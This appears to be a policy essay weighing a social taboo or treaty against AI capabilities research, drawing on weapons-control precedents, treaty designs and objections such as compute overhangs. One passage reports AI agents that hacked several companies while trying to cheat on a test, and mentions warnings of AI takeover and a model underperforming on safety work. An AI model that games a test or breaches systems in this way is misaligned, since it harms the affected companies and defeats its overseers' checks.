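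The taboo on germ warfare failed to stop this work partly because vaccine research uses much of the same equipment, which gave the laboratories an innocent explanation. The public also didn't know about the programme, so they couldn't object. Those who did know could tell themselves they were defending their country against an enemy that was cheating too. The taboo may still have had some effect, because the Soviet government went to great lengths to hide the work and never openly used the weapons.

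### Bombs that countries decided not to build

The record on nuclear weapons is better. By most counts, around 30 countries have explored or pursued a bomb, but only ten have built one. South Africa, one of the ten, dismantled its six bombs around 1990.

Countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden worked on a bomb for about two decades, but public opposition grew, the armed forces had other uses for the money, and in 1968 the government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea backed down in the 1970s when the United States threatened to withdraw support. Taiwan's programme ended in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist and CIA informant, fled to the United States and the US government demanded that the work stop. Argentina and Brazil, which had each feared the other's research, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

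The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee argues in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) that the treaty also changed what countries admired, so that having nuclear weapons no longer seemed a mark of a modern state. Other scholars give more weight to American protection and pressure. Both probably mattered, but they are hard to separate because a government that gives in to an ally's threats has good reason to say it acted on principle.

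Several differences help explain why nuclear restraint worked better than the ban on biological weapons. Making the material for a nuclear bomb takes large, unusual plants, and the nuclear treaty came with inspectors, though Iraq and Libya still ran secret programmes after they joined. Most of the countries that gave up their nuclear programmes also depended on a stronger ally that could protect or punish them, while nobody had that power over the Soviet Union.

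The nuclear record is therefore less encouraging for AI than the figure of ten in 30 suggests. It shows that powerful countries can persuade weaker ones not to build a weapon, but the powerful countries kept their own. A taboo on AI capabilities research would have to bind the United States and China first. They have no protector to reassure them, and few others could punish them for cheating.

The superpowers did agree to some restraint. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of each other's missile sites. But inspectors can count missiles, and it would be much harder for them to check whether researchers had come up with better ideas for AI.

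### What law and stigma can do for each other

A law can specify which research to shun, and an official body can decide doubtful cases, such as research into cheaper ways to train a language model.

Stigma can in turn lead people to report research that inspectors would miss. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on AI research, and thinks informers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at uncovering secret projects. Governments could pay informers, as an American programme for reporting financial crime does. It offers them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informers and their families. Under another proposal, at least five employees from different parts of an organisation would regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Scher admits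 that a skilled cheat could get round this, but several people would have to lie.

Both measures work better if staff think the research is wrong. Pasechnik and Chang each exposed a programme that foreign governments had struggled to see clearly. But Pasechnik did so about 15 years after the Soviet Union began its expansion, and a similar lag would be far too long if AGI were otherwise going to arrive in the 2030s. Staff can also refuse to take part without informing on anyone, which is safer for them and may be more common. Refusals would hurt a secret project that has to recruit from a small group of experts, even if nobody reported it.

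### A draft treaty that bans research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose limits on training runs were described earlier, combines several of these ideas. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI systems.

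The research ban would cover work that could significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI, make training much cheaper, improve AI chips, or let developers train a model across scattered sites that inspectors might not find. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. A less dangerous category would remain legal under supervision. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, as long as the work didn't advance general abilities.

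Mid-sized training runs could use only methods from an approved list. This would limit what a secret research group could gain from a new method, because using it at the large, monitored sites would reveal it to inspectors. Each country would also track where former capabilities researchers worked. Scher and colleagues think governments could begin by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They expect pushing dangerous research "outside of accepted social norms" to have a large effect.

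Inspections of suspicious sites look like a weak point in the treaty. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council had agreed by consensus. The council would begin with just the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. But both would still have their own spies and satellites, and blocking an inspection would arouse suspicion.

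Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't make others stop, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Under the treaty, members would keep chips from countries that stayed outside. They could then impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist.

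On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more broadly for a research ban. They compare better chips and better algorithms to two horses pulling the same cart off a cliff, so stopping only one isn't enough. They guess that making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

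If the ban removed 99.9% of research effort, the earlier illustration would give a delay of 8.4 years. But the 0.1% of people who carried on could account for much more than 0.1% of the effort, because some of them might work in a government laboratory with tens of thousands of chips. If such laboratories kept up a tenth of the world's effort, the delay would be 3.7 years.

Another page on the same website, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, says that "social taboos would help, too", and gives the pause on recombinant DNA as a precedent. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that scientists would stop voluntarily, because many people in the field admire those who advance AI and companies pay them very well. They therefore think laws would almost certainly be necessary. They think shame would mainly strengthen a ban, because anyone who continued would have to work without funding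 or respectable colleagues.

### Visible buildings and invisible ideas

The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips, each using about as much electricity as an average American home. Satellites can detect the buildings, the heat they give off and the power lines that supply them. A government could hide a site inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calculates that 200,000 chips would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

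Algorithm research leaves much less to find. As described earlier, people used less than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Few people have the skills for this research, so inspectors can look for them instead of chips. Scher warns that this will stop working if AI systems can do the research themselves. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts who might feel ashamed, defect or talk to their friends, so a rule that relies on informers would lose its main source of evidence.

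Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much detection an agreement needs. In the first column of the table, a country that gets away with racing alone receives 3.2, but it receives only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and starts racing too. A 32% chance of discovery in time lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement. So deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection. But a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so this level of detection offers little protection if a single success could be fatal.

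Time to respond runs out as both countries acquire more chips, so Gan's example agreement lasts only about 19 months. It runs out faster when the rivals are more alike. In the main example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up, but it would need only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. At the assumed cost of monitoring, two countries with equal computing power could not begin an agreement. Halving that cost would make one possible, at least at first.

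The agreement could also last longer if both countries promised to do the same safety research and let each other check. Stopping together would then be safer and more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement from 19 months to nearly 26.

Fear of AI can even weaken an agreement. The agreement deters cheating only if a country expects its rival to resume racing when it discovers the cheating. But a rival that thinks a race between them would very probably destroy both countries may prefer to keep waiting, in which case the threat doesn't deter cheating. In Gan's scenario where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the threat isn't credible for the first six months, until safety research has made a race less deadly. At the assumed monitoring cost, the agreement in this scenario works only from about month six to month ten.

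This is consistent with the third column of the table, where both countries stop without any threat because even a country racing alone faces an 80% risk. In Gan's scenario, a country that cheats alone can still hope to gain. An agreement is therefore in most danger when one government is terrified of AI and the other isn't. To make restraint safer, a taboo would have to spread at roughly the same rate in rival countries, or come with other penalties for cheating, such as sanctions.

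### What companies and governments wanted in late 2026

Few of the people who could impose such restraint have asked for a taboo. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, comes closest by calling for a prohibition until certain conditions are met. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes an American Enterprise Institute article, which replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The article cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a route to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

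Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must improve its most capable systems more slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Amodei also thought that democracies could slow down only to the extent that they kept their lead over China, and that the more ambitious global agreements were unlikely.

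In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside tests, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. These laws would treat capabilities research as respectable work that needs supervision, much as the rules after Asilomar treated genetic engineering.

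The companies also have a lot of money at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large can slow down a little if its rivals do too, but it would struggle to pay for the computing if it stopped improving its products.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than any of these executives. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 23 September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and support from some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.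 A company could face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence abroad. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

A bill like this could help a taboo even if it failed, by making a ban sound like an ordinary political position. But it could also make AI a partisan issue, and one party's supporters might then defend capabilities research because the other party condemned it.

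President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed to be using the word just as a better name for AI, because he thought "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. He may not have been endorsing the kind of system that Sanders wants to ban. But he also said he would not stifle the industry's growth, and a president who praises superintelligence before the world's governments makes it harder for others to treat building it as disgraceful.

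David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would protect established companies from competitors, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Huang has an obvious interest, since Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, but so does Amodei, whose company already has the approval and staff that new rules might demand.

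Governments have agreed on little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration called the Paris Call, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised outside tests "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

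China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control, but it also objects to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials see American restrictions on chips as this kind of obstruction. In August 2025 the Chinese government published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI rapidly through the economy. These policies would be hard to reconcile with a taboo on AI research as a whole, though they don't commit China to building superintelligence.

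Some leading Chinese scientists have supported narrower limits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, signed that statement and later the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A shared norm against self-improving AI might therefore be easier to establish in both countries than one against capabilities research in general. It would also cover what Amodei's waiting period and the employees' July letter are meant to slow. But companies already use AI to help build new AI systems, so governments would have to decide how much human approval is enough and find a way to check that rivals were obtaining it.

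## Could a taboo backfire?

A delay helps only if people are safer when AGI arrives. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would make people less safe by making progress more abrupt, weakening safety research and pushing the work towards less careful countries. Other critics worry more that people would miss out on cures, or that the stigma would remain after the danger had passed.

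### Chips and ideas that pile up

An overhang is a stock of unused compute or ideas that would allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities once a pause ends. Chipmakers might keep improving chips for games and science while nobody trained stronger AI systems. Belrose noted that the computing power per dollar of graphics chips had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a five-year pause would end with chips that offered four times as much computing power per dollar.

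Suppose AGI is six years away and all the remaining work is divisible. As in the earlier illustration, three tenths of progress comes from compute and λ is 0.5. For five years nobody trains a more capable model, but the stock of chips grows as before, and a tenth of the research effort continues on paper and on small machines. By the end of the pause, the unused chips are worth 1.5 years of ordinary progress and the unused ideas about 1.1 years. If companies can apply both almost at once, only 3.4 years of work remain. AGI then arrives 8.4 years from the start instead of six, so the five-year pause delays it by only 2.4 years. If companies also doubled their research effort to catch up, the delay would shrink to 1.6 years.

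The earlier formula also gives a delay of 2.4 years for a five-year taboo that leaves a tenth of the effort, because it assumes people use each gain as it comes. In this example, the overhang makes 2.6 years of progress arrive within months, which leaves safety researchers little chance to find the faults in one model before a much stronger one replaces it. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe comes from sudden jumps like this.

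The effect disappears if the stock of chips stops growing and nobody collects ideas during the pause. A five-year pause then delays AGI by the full five years. The effect also disappears if governments slowly release what has built up, so that progress resumes at its old speed, but Belrose doubts they would manage that.

Something like a hardware overhang built up before 2012, when researchers showed what neural networks could do on gamers' graphics chips. Ideas can also accumulate unused. For a few years, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew that language models do better when they reason step by step. Companies later heard of this and began training models to do it.

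The best reply is that a taboo would also reduce demand for chips. AI companies are the main customers for the most advanced chips, and without them manufacturers would have less money for new factories. Some researchers have also defended capabilities work as a way to use up an overhang before it grows dangerous, but this can bring AGI closer too, because it shows investors what is possible and gives everyone longer to build on the result. Chip makers' spending plans would be the best evidence of how large an overhang a taboo would create. If they kept building factories after a serious limit on training, the overhang would be large.

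### The careful leave first

Disapproval most affects people who already have doubts. Suppose three in ten researchers are unusually careful about safety, and a taboo drives out all of them and nobody else. If two years of sequential work and four years of divisible work remain, AGI would arrive about six months late, built by the researchers who worried least about safety.

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) objects, for a similar reason, to careful people stopping alone. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a worldwide pause, hopefully lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to stay ahead and then pause together near the end, for as long as their lead lasts. A six-month lead would give them six months to do safety research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. A company that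 had stopped years earlier would have no lead to use this way.

Some evidence suggests that a careful company behaves differently. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Outsiders have only the company's word for the original start date, but the blogger believes there was a delay because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

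Zvi Mowshowitz answers Alexander in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it. He accepts that people should prepare a fallback, and that the fallback would be weaker if every careful company and employee stopped. But he expects a moderate number of resignations to help, because they raise the alarm. Anthropic lost one researcher when Jacob Coxon resigned, but his resignation brought AI risk to national television, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, and within days Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on the subject.

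Much of this dispute depends on whether the fallback would work. Alexander gives a really good version of it a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect a lead of 6 to 12 months to be enough. If Habryka is right, the world loses little when careful people leave, because they would not have saved it by staying.

Selection could also happen between companies. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, warned that public pressure might constrain the companies that talk about AGI and employ safety teams, while others avoided it by saying they only build powerful tools. Belrose predicted that the least careful researchers would work remotely for laboratories in countries without a pause. Some of the work might also move into secret state programmes.

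OpenAI lost several well-known safety staff in 2024, so researchers should be able to compare its later record with those of companies that kept their safety staff. The comparison would be rough because the companies differ in many other ways. Data on how often safety staff have stopped or changed a release would be more useful, but companies rarely publish it.

### Does safety research need better models or more time?

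Belrose thinks safety researchers learn as engineers do, by watching something fail and fixing it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. She considers that work useless at best, and notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of it, has since admitted failure.

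By contrast, the methods that turned raw language models into helpful assistants improved quickly once researchers had language models to try them on. Belrose also thinks safety and capabilities are almost inseparable, since the same methods made the models more useful. If so, people who condemned capabilities research would also be condemning much safety research.

The history is less one-sided than she suggests. One of her main examples of progress is training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an early version of that method in 2017, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The field was also tiny before 2020, so a lack of people may explain its poor results as much as a lack of models does.

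*Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, whose definition of alignment Belrose borrowed, said in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better place. Mowshowitz, who wrote that account, has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

A pause today would also leave researchers with much better models to study than GPT-4. In 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test. Researchers could spend years working out why agents do such things, and how to catch them, without needing stronger models. They could also use the time to protect models from theft. But they can't confirm that a method works on systems smarter than people until such systems exist. This is one reason Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to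 berth", which means moving quickly toward AGI and slowing down in the final stages (Mindplex, *Bostrom on AI development*, 2026).

Alexander's plan also needs AI that is good at safety research. A capable AI may not be good at it, since *AI #194* reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

A new Anthropic policy gives safety researchers a little of both time and models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but staff may use it for alignment and security. Two weeks is too short to achieve much, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. A period of several months, with outsiders checking which work counts, would show how much safety researchers can do with a head start.

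Somebody could also test Belrose's objection against the past three years by listing the safety results that have proved most useful and working out which of them researchers could have obtained with the models of 2023. If the 2023 models would have been enough for most of them, the objection is weak. If most of them depended on later models, a long pause would hold back safety research along with everything else.

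### Cures that come later

Amodei (2024) writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate how radical AI's benefits could be, and that biologists with powerful AI might make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, so about 150 million people would die during a delay of 2.4 years. AGI would not have saved all of them, and might have saved only a few at first, because new medicines have to pass trials and reach patients. If it would have saved one in twenty, more than seven million people would die because of the delay.

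Those numbers are enormous, but a failed attempt at AGI might kill everyone. If we count only the 8.2 billion or so people now alive and treat every death as equally bad, a delay that leads to 7.5 million deaths would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 0.1 percentage points to break even. If AGI would have saved all 150 million, the delay would have to lower that chance by nearly two points. Someone who puts the danger at 10% could easily believe that two more years of safety research would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 1% could not.

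Bostrom is less patient partly because he also counts the centuries of life that survivors might gain. But he leaves out the risk to humanity's long-term future, which he says matters to the overall answer.

Some of AI's benefits don't depend on AGI. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected to the choice between superintelligence and no progress, because people can do very ambitious things with AI that is neither general nor autonomous. If specialised systems greatly speed up drug development over the next few years, fewer people would die because of a delay to AGI, but only if the taboo didn't cover those systems.

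### A stigma that outlives the danger

A taboo could backfire if researchers found a way to build AGI safely but nobody would fund them because the subject was still considered disgraceful. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) fears a similar outcome from any pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably start an AI winter, a long slump in money and interest, and restarting would then be difficult. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

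In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. She compares those who fear it to somebody on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they would both call it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. They see the choice as one between rushing and doing the job properly, and they think rushing would destroy the benefits along with everyone who hoped for them.

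The overhang objection and wolajacy's objection are hard to combine. The first is that chips will accumulate during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards, while the second is that investment will collapse and progress will never recover. Both could be partly true, but if investment collapsed, far fewer chips would accumulate. A campaigner who mainly wants more time might even welcome a mild AI winter.

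Past cases support Grace more than wolajacy, though not uniformly. AI funding in Britain recovered about ten years after the Lighthill report, neural networks came back into favor twice, and the reluctance to study geoengineering ended within three years of a famous scientist's essay. Laws can also be loosened and later tightened. The investor Marc Andreessen has likened resistance to AI to Britain's Victorian "red flag" laws, which required a man to walk in front of motor vehicles. According to Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878 and repealed the laws in 1896, after a small, wealthy motoring lobby had formed. It abolished speed limits in 1931 but brought back a limit in towns in 1935, after cars had killed more than 7,000 people in a year.

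Nuclear power is a more worrying precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities did not start building another new reactor until 2013. High costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, but public fear made reactors slower and more expensive to build.

The harm from a long stop depends on what other dangers people face in the meantime. Carlsmith estimates that catastrophes unrelated to AI have a 0.1% chance of happening each year. At that rate, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, and a delay of a century adds nearly ten. A stigma that averted a large risk from AI would therefore still be worthwhile if it lasted a decade too long, but it might not be if it lasted for centuries.

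### Blaming the wrong thing

PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which only 36% of Americans thought AI would mostly help people in their country, which put the United States among the five least optimistic of 37 countries. If a taboo grew out of that general distrust, hospitals might avoid software that finds tumours while AI companies kept a few well-paid teams working on AGI. Public anger about recreational LSD use similarly hurt psychiatrists who studied the drug.

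People can distinguish between related technologies when the difference is easy to see, as they did when they condemned human cloning but came to accept IVF. Pollsters could test whether people do this with AI by asking the same respondents over time about medical software, chatbots and attempts to build superintelligence. If disapproval of all three rises together, campaigners are creating a taboo against AI in general instead of the intended one against capabilities research.

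The label could also become partisan. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, links AI's critics to the 1980s campaign to halt nuclear weapons production, which the columnist Charles Krauthammer had called "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Voters might also divide along party lines, as Americans did over climate change from the 1990s onwards.

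So far, politicians and commentators are more divided than voters. In Politico's September poll, more of Trump's voters supported a pause than opposed one. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a podcast episode urging listeners to work on AI safety, Rodriguez lists Bill Gates, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the pope as supporters of tighter limits. Even the PJ Media columnist, who calls Sanders the "Luddite-in-Chief", had reluctantly concluded that a slowdown or pause might be necessary. A conservative reader could accept that conclusion from him but reject it from Sanders, so who makes the case may matter a good deal. Repeating the September poll with the same wording would show whether the parties are moving apart.

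### Would a law or treaty have the same problems?

A taboo would delay new medicines as much as any other slowdown of the same length, such as one caused by a treaty or a shortage of electricity. Safety researchers would also wait longer for stronger models. A law could license a few monitored training runs for them, but a taboo has no formal way to grant exceptions, so people might condemn a researcher who trained a powerful model even if she did it to study safety.

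Any pause can leave an overhang of unused chips. Under a treaty, governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production as well as training, and could raise the limits a little each year. A taboo, by contrast, tends to weaken first among the people who care least about disapproval, so the first to use the stockpiled chips might be the most reckless.

A taboo also leaves the field with a worse selection of researchers than a law does, because careful people quit while careless people are free to continue. A law with inspectors and fines restrains people who feel no shame, and researchers who support it can keep their jobs until it takes effect. Partisanship also weakens a taboo more than a law. A legislature can pass a law with a bare majority, and the law then binds the people who opposed it. But if half the country admires AI researchers, a researcher shunned by the other half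 can find friends among the admirers.

A taboo seems less likely than a treaty to produce an oppressive government. Belrose fears that a worldwide ban would need a global authority powerful enough to become a permanent tyranny. If almost nobody wanted to do the research, governments would need fewer inspectors and less surveillance to stop the few who did. But a community that ruins people's careers on suspicion can also be oppressive, and the accused have no court to defend themselves in.
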